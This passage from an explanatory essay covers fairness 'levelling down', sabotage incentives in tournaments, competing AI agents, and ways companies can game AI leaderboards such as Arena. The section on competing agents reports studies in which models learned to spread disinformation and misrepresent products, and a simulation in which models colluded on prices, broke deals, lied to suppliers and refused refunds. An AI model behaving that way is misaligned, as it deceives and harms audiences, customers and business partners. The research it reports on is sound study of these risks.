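Levelling down sometimes serves a purpose other than closing the gap. Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss Benton County in Oregon, which stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the validity of the state's marriage law was in dispute. Supporters of same-sex marriage saw this as a temporary step towards marriage for everyone. Officials in Jackson, Mississippi, had the opposite aim when they closed the city's public swimming pools rather than desegregate them. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971.

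A developer could copy the Oregon tactic by keeping a model degraded for its largest group of customers until it works acceptably for all groups. This could work because few companies would buy the model in the meantime. Parity can also be reasonable when the good is scarce. A college that cannot afford to give its women's teams what it spends on men's football may have to cut the football budget. Recall in cancer screening is different, because finding a man's tumour does not make it harder to find a woman's.

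Another defence, drawing on the deontic view, is that a public body arguably owes people equal protection from its mistakes, whatever its average accuracy. This seems right, but on Parfit's account such a duty supports improving predictions for the worse-served group and does not entitle that group to have the other group's predictions made worse. Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, goes further and rejects parity as an explanation of what is wrong with indirect discrimination by an algorithm. He argues that equal shares of positive decisions, equal accuracy, and equal proportions of false positives among errors are all open to levelling-down objections. On his account, such discrimination is bad when and because it causes harm.

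A gap in error rates can still be a useful warning. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that it is a good reason to investigate a model, but they object to using it to choose one.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured the loss on four prediction tasks built from US census surveys. One method he tested, threshold optimisation, sets a different decision threshold for each group to achieve equalised odds, meaning equal true-positive and false-positive rates. Predictions for every group can then be only as good as the best the model can achieve for the group it predicts worst, so predictions for the other groups have to get worse.

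The method lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and for the worst-off combination of race and sex. On a measure that weights positive and negative cases equally, the losses were 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points for that group.

Threshold optimisation can level down severely, but an auditor who also limited the loss of accuracy would have rejected most of these models. Of the cases in which threshold optimisation narrowed a race or sex gap, only 1.7% stayed within one point of the original model's accuracy. Among those, the results for combinations of race and sex got worse in 61.7%. Rerunning the ordinary model with a different random seed produced the same pattern 55.0% of the time, and Tomar could not distinguish the two rates statistically.

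*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) provides evidence from a working system. Under a settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta must bring the mix of people who see a housing ad closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. The settlement measures this by how many times the ad is shown, not how many people see it, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced.

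The researchers ran 36 pairs of identical ads, with Meta's fairness system switched on for one ad in each pair. The system reduced the imbalance, as the settlement required, but it also cut the number of people reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching them by 12.0%. For a hair product ad, the researchers compared Black with white users and women with men in three audiences. In four of those six comparisons, both groups saw less of the ad.

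Balancing exposure did not require that loss. When the researchers split the same $20 budget equally among four campaigns, one for each combination of race and sex, they usually reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Splitting the budget does not guarantee equal exposure, and the budgets were small, but the result suggests that the problem was Meta's method more than the aim of balance.

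*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a remedy for levelling down, tested in simulated ad auctions. Fairness rules levelled users down when advertisers competed strongly for their attention. The remedy required the platform to show the important ads as many times in total as it would have without the rules. With the total fixed, one group can lose showings only if another gains them, which rules out pure levelling down.

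Developers can also report levelling down directly. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026) lists groups from worst-served to best-served under the original system. The score is the fraction of groups that improve before the first one that does not. If the three worst-served of four groups improve and the best-served does not, the score is three-quarters. A method that closes the gap only by harming the best-served group scores zero, because the worst-served group has not improved.

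### Sabotage in tournaments

The economist Edward Lazear's *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989) gives the standard account of why people harm rivals. Two workers, Gus and Fay, compete for a prize, such as a promotion, and the one with the higher output wins. Each can work harder or sabotage the other, for instance by withholding information. Because only the difference in output matters, Gus gains as much by lowering Fay's output by one unit as by raising his own by one.

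In a simplified version, let W be the amount by which the winner's pay exceeds the loser's. Let g be the increase in a worker's chance of winning from one extra unit of lead when the two are level, h the output the rival loses from one act of sabotage, and c what that act costs the saboteur. Sabotage pays if

W × g × h > c.

Suppose the winner gets £1,000 more than the loser, and each unit of output by which Gus leads Fay adds 5 percentage points to his chance of winning. Each unit is then worth £50 to him. If Gus can produce an extra unit at a personal cost of £40, or reduce Fay's output by a unit at a personal cost of £30, both are worth doing, but sabotage gains him more. If the firm halves the prize, each unit is worth £25 and Gus does neither. Lazear concluded that firms whose workers can harm one another have a reason to keep pay more equal, even though a smaller prize also weakens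 the incentive to work.

Paying Gus £50 for each unit produced would keep the incentive to work and remove the incentive to sabotage. Employers still use rankings because rank can be easier to judge than output, and because a bad year for the whole firm affects both workers alike.

Harming a rival is less useful when there are many of them. In a race between two, it is as good as improving. Among fifty competitors, harming one rival leaves 48 others unaffected, while improving helps against all 49. The incentive to harm rivals is therefore strongest when few competitors are close enough to win.

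### AI agents that compete

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. Twenty simulated people compared two messages about the same product, political candidate or news story, and the model learned from the message that most of them preferred. In the version shown here, it also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. A separate model then checked for misconduct.

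| Model, task and type of misconduct | Wins against its untrained version | Misconduct before | Misconduct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, social media, disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, elections, disinformation | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Llama, sales, misrepresentation | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, sales, misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, social media, disinformation | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

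El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but misconduct increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of misconduct they examined. The large percentage increases they highlight, such as 188.6% for the first row, start from low levels. In the fourth row, misconduct rose although the model barely won more often, and in the last, it fell although the model won more often, so misconduct and winning did not always rise together.

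These models could win only by writing a message that the audience preferred, not by sabotaging a rival, so any deception harmed the audience. El and Zou mainly compare trained models with untrained ones. To show that relative scoring caused the deception, they would also need to train a model on an absolute rating of each message, such as how likely a customer is to buy. That model might have learned to exaggerate just as much.

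Agents have more ways to affect one another in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI safety company Andon Labs in which models run competing vending machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulated year in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed and could email one another under pseudonyms. The models began to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

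Undercutting takes customers from a rival, but it also brings in money, so an agent would have a reason to do it even if it didn't care about its rank. A desire for money explains price-fixing better than a desire to come first does, because an agreement that raises every balance equally doesn't change the ranking.

Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* says that misconduct is more pronounced in the Arena than in the single-agent version. It attributes this to the combination of competition, a messaging channel and weak oversight, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one of them. Competition also does not seem to make misconduct necessary. Blockchain News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* reports a claim by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, that his company's model won with clean tactics while Anthropic's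 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Altman is not a neutral source, and the reported victims were suppliers and customers, not the competing agent.

Neither experiment, as reported, isolates relative scoring as the cause of misconduct. To do that, a test would keep the rivals, messages and oversight the same and change only whether each agent was told to maximise its own balance or to finish first. It would also offer every agent a way to damage a rival's business at some cost to itself and with no extra sales, which an agent aiming only to maximise its own balance would have no reason to accept.

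## Submitting many versions and reporting the best

An AI company can climb a ranking without improving its product or harming a rival if it enters several versions and keeps only the best result. This works because luck affects every score in a ranking based on votes.

### How a model arena works

The best-known ranking of this kind is Arena, which launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The models' names then appear. Arena's *FAQ* says votes count towards the ranking only if the models were still anonymous when the visitor voted.

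The arena could rank models by the share of votes they win, but a model that happened to face weak opponents would then look too good. It instead scores them with the Bradley–Terry model, which reward models also use. If models i and j have scores Sᵢ and Sⱼ on the arena's scale, the chance that a voter prefers i is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Sⱼ − Sᵢ)/400)).

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 17 points gives 52.4%, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%. Nobody knows the true scores, so the arena works backwards and finds the scores that make the actual votes most likely. If two models faced only each other and one won 60% of the votes, it would come out 70 points ahead. (If every pair meets equally often, the resulting order is the same as under the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks below it.)

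*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much such a score varies by chance. After n evenly matched battles, the score's standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is about 347/√n points, which is 11 points after 1,000 battles and 6.3 after 3,000.

These errors matter because the leading models have similar scores. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model won 58% of votes against the model in 20th place. By the formula, that is a lead of 56 points, or an average of about three points per place.

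### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a company enters two identical models. Their true scores are equal, but one will get luckier votes and so a higher estimated score. Since the two estimates are right on average, the higher one must be too high on average and the lower one too low.

The best score tends to rise as the number of entries grows. It falls below the true score only if every entry does, which has a chance of one in four with two entries and one in 1,024 with ten. In general, if F(x) is the chance that one estimate is x or less, the chance that the highest of N independent estimates is x or less is F(x)ᴺ. This is smaller than F(x) unless F(x) is 0 or 1, so the highest estimate has a higher expected value than a single estimate whenever the estimates vary by chance.

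If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected excess is 0.56 standard errors for two identical entries and 1.54 for ten. The table gives both figures in points.

| Identical entries | Excess in standard errors | Points after 1,000 votes each | Points after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Increasing the number of entries from 27 to 50 adds little to the excess, but tripling the number of votes cuts it by about 40%.

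### Private tests before Llama 4

AI companies can test unreleased models in the arena under codenames. To find out how many they were testing, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed ten private variants to Google and 27 to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. They found another 16 Meta variants on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

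These counts rely on the models' own answers, which can be wrong, and the answers from another 14 private models did not identify their makers. The researchers could not see the private scores, so they could not measure how much Meta gained. Several of them work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete in the arena. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, as published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, says that the company with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

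The arena described that model as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). The arena then added the version of Llama 4 that Meta had released for download.

To measure the effect of luck directly, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the arena they were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models scored between them.

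The copies were identical, so the 17-point gap between their scores must be due to chance, and a gap of that size is quite ordinary. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If those margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the gap has a standard error of about 15. Identical models would then score at least 17 points apart about 27% of the time, and 12 points apart on average.

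LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* similarly defends the arena by noting that the two intervals overlap (it gives the lower score as 1054), so nothing suggests that the models differ. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company with both results could publish the 1069 and withdraw the 1052, and readers couldn't tell that it had chosen the luckier copy.

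The researchers also submitted two variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. By the same method, two equally good models would end up at least 38 points apart only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer one variant. Singh and colleagues call these scores the "extreme ends" of what they obtained, which makes luck a little more plausible. The intervals overlap here too, so overlap alone is weak evidence that two models are equally good.

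### How large the advantage is

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two conflicting figures for the advantage in its simulation. A summary of findings puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text puts it at about 50 points for 20. Testing more variants from the same family cannot lower the expected best score, so at least one figure must be wrong.

The 50-point figure has better support, because the paper's appendix repeats it and explains the calculation. The published abstract gives no figure. The 100-point figure may be left over from an earlier draft, since *Feedback on Figure 7*, the arena's technical reply, criticises a graph that showed a gain of that size.

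Both figures reflect luck and real differences in quality between the simulated variants. According to the reply, the result depends almost entirely on the size of those differences, which Singh and colleagues had to assume. Suppose a company tests 20 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, with 3,000 votes for each. The best score will be about 39 points above the family's average, with about 36 of those points coming from a better model and fewer than four from luck. If all 20 variants were identical, the best score would be only 12 points too high, entirely because of luck.

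Estimates of the gain from luck are fairly close. For 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, LMArena reports about 11 points and the table gives 14. The appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 17.7, but it uses a rough formula that overstates the maximum when the number of tests is this small. Where places are three points apart, even 11 points would move a model up three or four places.

The arena's operators welcome the other component, the real improvement from choosing a better model. According to The Decoder, they wrote that if testing helps companies build models that millions of people prefer, "that's a positive thing". This seems right. But a company that tests many variants can still outrank one that has generally stronger models and enters only once. Singh and colleagues showed this in a simulation, although the winning variant in such a case may deserve its place.

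A variant may also suit the arena's voters without being better in general. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model on different shares of arena data. As the share rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate against Llama-3.1-8B rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test made from arena questions. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objects that the test made from arena questions has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore shows that a company can fit a model to the arena's kind of question, but not how much this would improve the model's results with human voters.

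Private testing also gives a company this kind of data, because the company sees the prompts that users send to its models. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the arena's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

### The arena's rules

Singh and colleagues call private testing an undisclosed policy. LMArena replies that its rules have been public since March 2024. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the arena, said that companies could test unreleased models anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a model, but it described the steps for one model at a time. After the criticism, LMArena promised to state explicitly that any company may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier wording was unclear. It also denies favouring large companies, and says that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI tested.

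The arena's best argument is that the inflation from luck shrinks once a model is public, because the new votes played no part in choosing it. Suppose a company picks the best of ten identical variants after 3,000 votes each, so the winner's score is about 10 points too high. The expected excess falls to 5 points if the arena pools those votes with 3,000 new ones, and to zero if it counts only the new ones.

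In 2025, LMArena said that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, the arena would label a model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. With eleven identical variants, the winner's score would again start about 10 points too high. If the arena pooled all the votes, the score would still be about 6 points too high when the label came off.

The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows private testing and sets no numerical limit on variants. A test normally runs until the model has at least 1,000 votes, but the company that submitted it may withdraw it sooner. Arena sends the results privately. If the company releases a model after testing it, Arena labels the score "preliminary" until the model has "enough" fresh votes, but doesn't specify how many are enough. The April 30, 2026 version of the policy, *Live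 and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, already had the same rules.

Arena applies a stricter rule to models that are already public. Once it starts testing one, it keeps testing it and publishes the score. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private variant's score too, and to limit each company to a few variants at a time, such as three. The current policy does neither, but it requires a company that wants a score listed before release to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. This requirement addresses the confusion over Llama 4.

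Arena has also started collecting more votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began turning 10% of ordinary chat sessions into battles in March 2026 and started counting those votes in May. Visitors in these sessions tended to favour the answer on the left, so Arena added a term to the Bradley–Terry calculation to correct for that. More votes reduce the effect of luck on every score, so a company gains less by submitting many versions and reporting the best.

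### Clones that everyone can see

Even if every score were published, companies would still have a reason to enter a model more than once, though they could no longer hide bad results. Hays and colleagues studied clones (copies or near-copies of a competitor entered as separate competitors) in an arena where every entry is public. They assumed that a company cares about having the top model on one or more leaderboards, such as the one for all models or the one for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Under that assumption, a clone that performs badly does the company little harm.

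Even if votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, which is the most favourable case for that model, adding a clone has two effects. It gives the company another chance at a high score, which always helps. It also gives every other model a new opponent, which can raise or lower their scores.

Their theorem says that the first effect wins when three conditions hold:

- The model has a real chance of coming first on leaderboards that matter to the company.
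- There is also a real chance that none of the company's models comes first on them.
- The arena has enough models, and enough votes for each pair, to make the second effect small.

A company in this position raises its expected benefit by submitting another copy. Luck makes a clone useful, and it still matters when the theorem requires many votes. This is because the theorem holds the chance of winning fixed, and a model can have such a chance only if luck still affects the result. With unlimited votes, the order would be certain and, apart from exact ties, no model would meet the first two conditions together.

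The clearest example has n companies, each with one equally good model, so each has a 1/n chance of coming first. If one company submits k copies and the others submit one each, its chance becomes

k / (k + n − 1).

With ten companies, submitting two copies of its model raises a company's chance of ranking first from 10% to 18%, ten copies raise it to 53%, and 81 copies raise it to 90%, even though the model is no better.

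Real models differ in quality, so Hays and colleagues also ran simulations based on the arena's scores and vote counts on January 1, 2026. They treated the published scores as true, added between one and five clones of each model in turn, and recorded how far the best copy rose in the ranking. Some models gained seven or more places from a single clone.

The largest gains came on specialised leaderboards, such as the one for coding, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average. The models that gained most had many rivals with similar scores, so a few lucky points moved them up several places. The best and worst models gained almost nothing. Gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which has more votes per pair.

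### Making companies rank their own models

Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each company submits a ranking of its own models, from best to worst. The arena then estimates scores as usual, but lowers any score that is higher than the score of a model its maker ranked above it. If a company's estimated scores, in the order it chose, are S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, then

corrected score of the model in place k = the lowest of S₁, S₂, …, Sₖ.

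Suppose Cohere had to rank the two identical Aya-Vision copies before seeing any votes. If it ranked first the copy that went on to score 1052, the rule would lower the other copy's score from 1069 to 1052. If it ranked the other copy first, the scores would stay at 1069 and 1052. Either way, Cohere's best score would be the one its first choice received. Because the copies were identical, Cohere could not have known which would score higher, so its best score would be no higher on average than the score of a single entry.

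Taking the lowest score is essential. A similar scheme for academic peer review, in which researchers rank their own papers, in effect averages the scores that contradict their ranking. With two clones, averaging would remove only half of the benefit, reducing the expected excess from 0.56 standard errors to 0.28. Half the time, the company would have ranked the luckier copy first and would keep its high score. The rest of the time, both copies would get their average score, which is unbiased.

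Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes, a company can gain almost nothing by submitting anything other than one copy of each distinct model. The protection is approximate because clones still give rivals a new opponent. In the simulations, the average gain from cloning was close to zero, though a few models rose by up to about two places.

The rule also makes scores more accurate if companies rank their models correctly. Suppose every estimate is within 10 points of the true score. The lowest of several estimates is then within 10 points of the lowest true score among those models. If the ranking is correct, that is the true score of the model being scored, so the rule cannot increase the largest error. In the simulations, the rule brought the overall order closer to the true one even when companies made moderate mistakes in their rankings, but made it worse when the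 rankings were very inaccurate.

### Where companies may still misreport

A company may have a reason to rank its models wrongly on purpose. Suppose its closed model has a true score of 1210 and its open-weight model has a true score of 1200. Neither can win the overall leaderboard, but the open-weight model could win the open-weight leaderboard, where the best rival scores 1200. The votes then give the closed model an unlucky 1190 and the open-weight model 1205. If the company honestly ranked the closed model first, the rule lowers the open-weight model's score to 1190, and it loses. If the company ranked the open-weight model first, that model keeps its 1205 and wins. The company loses nothing it values by ranking them wrongly, because the closed model had no chance of winning either leaderboard.

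Applying the rule separately within each leaderboard fixes this. The closed model is not on the open-weight leaderboard, so an unlucky score for it cannot affect the result there. Hays and colleagues prove that a company submitting one copy of each model then does best by ranking them honestly, however few votes there are. However, two models could appear in opposite orders on different leaderboards, which might confuse users.

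Companies may also make honest mistakes in ranking their models, because they don't always know which ones people will prefer. Another version of the rule therefore ignores a company's ranking of two models when their confidence intervals do not overlap, because the votes are then enough to order them. Private tests could also help companies rank their models, and Hays and colleagues do not object to such tests as long as the arena calculates the public score only from new votes.

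A harder problem is that a real arena keeps accepting new models, so a company can submit clones one after another. It could enter a copy, wait for its score, and then enter a new copy ranked above the old one. The old score cannot lower the new one, because the rule takes into account only models ranked higher. The company could repeat this until a copy got a high score by luck, and would again be choosing the best of several noisy scores. Hays and colleagues leave this problem unsolved.

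## Adding or retiring rival models to move a ranking

A company that enters ten copies of its model hopes that one of them will get lucky votes. An extra entrant can also reverse the order of two other models without luck, even if it doesn't do well itself.

### How a losing candidate changes the winner

Suppose three voters prefer B to A and two prefer A to B, so B wins. Then C enters, and the voters rank all three candidates.

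| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | B | A | C |
| 2 | A | C | B |

The Borda count awards a point for each rival a voter ranks below. A gets one point from each of the three voters and two points from each of the remaining pair, for a total of 7. B gets two points from each of the three and none from the others, for a total of 6. A now wins, and C comes last with 2. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, and most voters still prefer B.

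A ballot's effect on the gap between A and B depends on how many candidates the voter ranks between them. A voter who ranks A directly above B gives A one more point than B, or two more if C is between them. Only A's supporters rank C there, so C's entry doubles their effect on the gap. They now give A a 4-point lead, which outweighs the 3-point lead the other voters give B.

Adding more copies of C increases the effect without limit. Suppose 90 voters prefer B to A and only ten prefer A to B. If nine copies of C enter, and only those ten voters rank them between A and B, each of the ten gives A a lead of ten points. A wins because those 100 points exceed the 90 that B gains over A from the other voters.

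### Irrelevant alternatives and clones

Voting theorists call the condition that the Borda count breaks here "independence of irrelevant alternatives". It requires the order of A and B to depend only on how each voter ranks A against B. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that giving it up is hard to avoid. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate his theorem for AI benchmarks that combine several tasks, treating the tasks as voters and the models as candidates. With at least three of each, no way of combining the tasks' rankings can meet all of these conditions:

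- It works for every possible set of rankings.
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the final ranking.
- No single task dictates the final ranking.
- The final order of two models depends only on their order in each task.

A defender of the Borda count could reply that C is not irrelevant, because A's supporters rank it between A and B, which may be a sign that they strongly prefer A to B. This is reasonable if nobody controls the list of candidates. But a competitor who can add candidates can also choose whose preferences look strong.

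In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman proposed a weaker condition, independence of clones. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) defines two candidates as clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. Removing one clone should leave the result unchanged, unless that clone was the winner, in which case the other should win. Clones need not be identical. A and C are clones in the example, although all five voters prefer A to C. Removing C gives the win back to B, so the Borda count fails even this weaker condition.

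Clones have the opposite effect under plurality voting, where each voter names one candidate. If B leads A by 60 votes to 40 and a near-copy of B takes 30 of B's votes, A wins with 40. Running similar candidates therefore tends to hurt a party under plurality but can help it under the Borda count.

A few rules do satisfy Tideman's condition. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. In the example it eliminates C, and B then beats A by three votes to two. Two others, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule, use the margins of head-to-head contests and also elect B.

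Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, study voting procedures that are not dictatorships and that respect unanimity, so a candidate whom everyone ranks first always wins. They prove that under any such procedure, candidates who cannot win can sometimes change the outcome by entering or withdrawing. Eraslan and McLennan's *Strategic candidacy for multivalued voting procedures* extends the framework to procedures that can return several winners and to voters who rank some candidates equally.

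An instant-runoff election with nine voters can show this. Suppose four voters rank A, B, C; three rank C, B, A; and two rank B, C, A. B has the fewest first places and is eliminated, and C then beats A by five votes to four. If A withdraws, B beats C by six votes to three. A loses either way, but A's supporters all prefer B to C, so A has a reason to withdraw. Tideman's condition does not rule this out, because A is not a clone of either rival.

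### Why arena scores have the same weakness

Arena scores follow the Borda order when every pair meets equally often, so, as with a Borda count, adding a model can reverse the order of two others. Suppose A, B and C are AI models, and a very large number of visitors prefer them in the same proportions as the five voters. With only A and B in the arena, B wins 60% of their battles and leads by 70 points. When C joins, A beats it every time, but B beats it only 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry scores then put A 53 points ahead of B, although B still wins most of their battles.

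No set of three scores can fit these results. B beats both of the others 60% of the time, which implies that A and C are equally good, yet A always beats C. Fitting the model therefore produces scores that predict only the right average win rate for each competitor. A's average is 70% and B's is 60%, so A comes first. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the version commonly used to train reward models also matches average win rates, apart from a correction term that keeps the scores from becoming extreme.

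The conflict arises because the visitors disagree, so more votes would not resolve it. More votes would, however, reduce the luck that makes clones useful in the analysis by Hays and colleagues. The self-ranking rule in that analysis would not help either, because it corrects lucky scores and A's lead over B involves no luck.

### Adding copies of another model

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested how far a company could raise its model's ranking by entering other models, a tactic political scientists call strategic nomination. The company enters copies of a model C that usually loses to the company's own model A but does better against A's rivals. Each copy is therefore an easier opponent for A than for the rivals.

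They used a public dataset of about 100,000 arena votes on 55 models. For each target model, they looked for the model whose copies would help it most, added as many as ten copies along with C's recorded battles, and recalculated the scores. The largest gain was 15 places, for a model that rose from 19th to fourth. Most gains were between one and seven places, and the average was 2.74. The models that gained most tended to have many rivals just above them, so a small change in score moved them up several places.

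The simulation may overstate what a company could achieve. The 55 models form 1,485 possible pairs, with an average of only about 67 votes per pair. A model may seem to do well against C partly by luck, and searching for the most helpful C tends to find such cases. Copying C's recorded battles then repeats those lucky results up to ten times. If a company entered real copies, they would receive new votes, and some of the advantage would probably disappear.

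Fleisig and colleagues found that the amount of manipulation needed for a given gain grew roughly in proportion to the size of their dataset. The live arena has about 300 models, and its main text leaderboard has more than five million votes. They think their results apply best to smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search. For ethical reasons, they did not try the method on a live ranking.

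### Giving lower places less weight

An arena could refuse to accept many similar models at once. Fleisig and colleagues also tried changing the calculation, borrowing from the Dowdall rule, a variant of the Borda count. That rule gives a voter's first choice one point, the second choice half a point, the third choice a third of a point, and so on.

In the five-voter example, this rule gives B 3.67 points and A 3.5, so B still wins after C enters. The protection is limited, because A wins if its supporters rank three copies of C between A and B. Two copies produce a tie, and without this rule one copy was enough for A to win.

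Arena visitors do not rank all the models, so Fleisig and colleagues had to adapt the rule. They first rank the models by how well they do head to head, then give more weight to wins by models near the top. The weight for the model in place r is

w = (1 − β) + β/r,

where β sets the strength of the adjustment. With β = 0, every win counts equally, as in the ordinary calculation.

| β | Average gain from added copies | Largest gain |
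|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.74 places | 15 places |
| 0.25 | 2.74 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 2.63 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 2.81 | 8 |
| 1 | 4.39 | 12 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer β = 0.75, which almost halves the largest gain but leaves the average gain about the same. The full adjustment makes the average gain much larger. The rule also changes the ranking when nobody is manipulating it. At β = 0.75, about 3% of pairs of models swap places, judging by the reported correlation between the old and new rankings. An arena would have to decide whether preventing a few very large jumps is worth these swaps.

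### What has happened in real rankings

Fleisig and colleagues checked whether the presence of some models in an arena already affects the order of others. They removed one family of models at a time, such as all the Claude models, and recalculated the ranking of the rest. They do not report that any company has entered copies of another model to manipulate an arena.

A family's presence moved other models by up to four places in either direction. The Claude models had the strongest effect, probably because one of them had taken part in 14,000 battles, more than any other model. Some models benefited from their own relatives, such as a Gemma variant that rose two places because of the other Gemma models. Removing the same number of battles at random explained some of these shifts but not all. The votes in this analysis are real, but the shifts are side effects of which models happened to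 be in the arena, and nothing suggests that anyone planned them.

The documented cases of deliberate nomination come from politics. The Pacific nation of Kiribati uses the Borda count for some elections, and Fleisig and colleagues cite research by Benjamin Reilly that found effective strategic voting and strategic nomination there. Nauru uses the Dowdall rule. According to the same research and a later study by Jon Fraenkel and Bernard Grofman, people there use the same tactics, but they seem to work far less well. This difference fits the arithmetic of the two rules, but the comparison is only suggestive because the countries differ in many other ways.

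### Models that the arena retires

An arena also changes its population when it stops showing older models to visitors. Singh and colleagues found that by spring 2025 the arena had almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models in their data, without telling the models' makers. Its public code listed only 47 models as retired.

The arena had retired 87.8% of open-weight models, 89% of fully open-source ones and 80% of proprietary ones. Its stated rule allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes if the same series had two newer models "and/or" more than three companies offered better models at the same price or less. Singh and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot check this rule, because it does not define a series or specify whose prices count.

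When the arena retires a model, it keeps the model's old votes in the calculation. This causes a problem because the model's record stops changing while visitors' requests continue to change. If the arena also deleted the votes, retiring a model would reverse the effect of adding it. In the example, deleting C and all its battles would put B back in front of A.

In one of Singh and colleagues' simulations, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% of the time on another. If they meet 100 times on each, B wins 110 of the 200 battles, or 55%, which gives it a lead of 35 points if no other models are involved. If the arena retires D before the second kind of task becomes common, it records only B's 90% win rate, which gives B a lead of 382 points. In the full four-model simulation, retiring D halfway through also changed the order of the other models. B and C ended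 up too high, and A and D too low.

The other risk is that retirement leaves too few links between models. The Bradley–Terry model can compare two models that have never met if they share an opponent or are linked by a longer chain of opponents. If two groups of models have no battles between them, the votes contain no information about which group is better. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among seven models. The calculation recovered the true order when every pair could meet, but got the order of the bottom four wrong when only certain pairs could.

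Both distortions appear only in simulations. Singh and colleagues did not show that the real arena had split into separate groups of models, or that it retired models to help anyone. A split seems unlikely while old votes still count, because each new model meets some that have already faced earlier ones. The shift in tasks is the more plausible danger, since Singh and colleagues found that visitors' requests had changed over time. They recommend publishing a full list of retired models and retiring the weakest 30% within each of the three types, so that no type loses more than its share.

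### Benchmarks that combine many tasks

The same problem affects benchmarks that involve no voters. Some of them rank models by how often each one beats the others across a set of tasks. Zhang and Hardt call these ordinal benchmarks and give an example with nine tasks:

| Number of tasks | Order of three models | Order after a fourth joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
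| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

Models 1 and 2 are tied with ten wins each before model 4 is added. Model 4 loses to model 2 on all nine tasks but beats model 1 on three. Model 2 then has 19 wins and model 1 has 16, although the order of the first three models has not changed on any task.

Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models on each of 11 ordinal benchmarks and searched for the weaker models whose inclusion would most disturb the order of that top fifth. On more than half of the benchmarks, some model moved at least half of the greatest possible distance. Half of that distance was only two places on seven of the benchmarks, which covered 26 models each and so had about five in the top fifth. On the larger benchmarks, with 67 models, it would be about six places.

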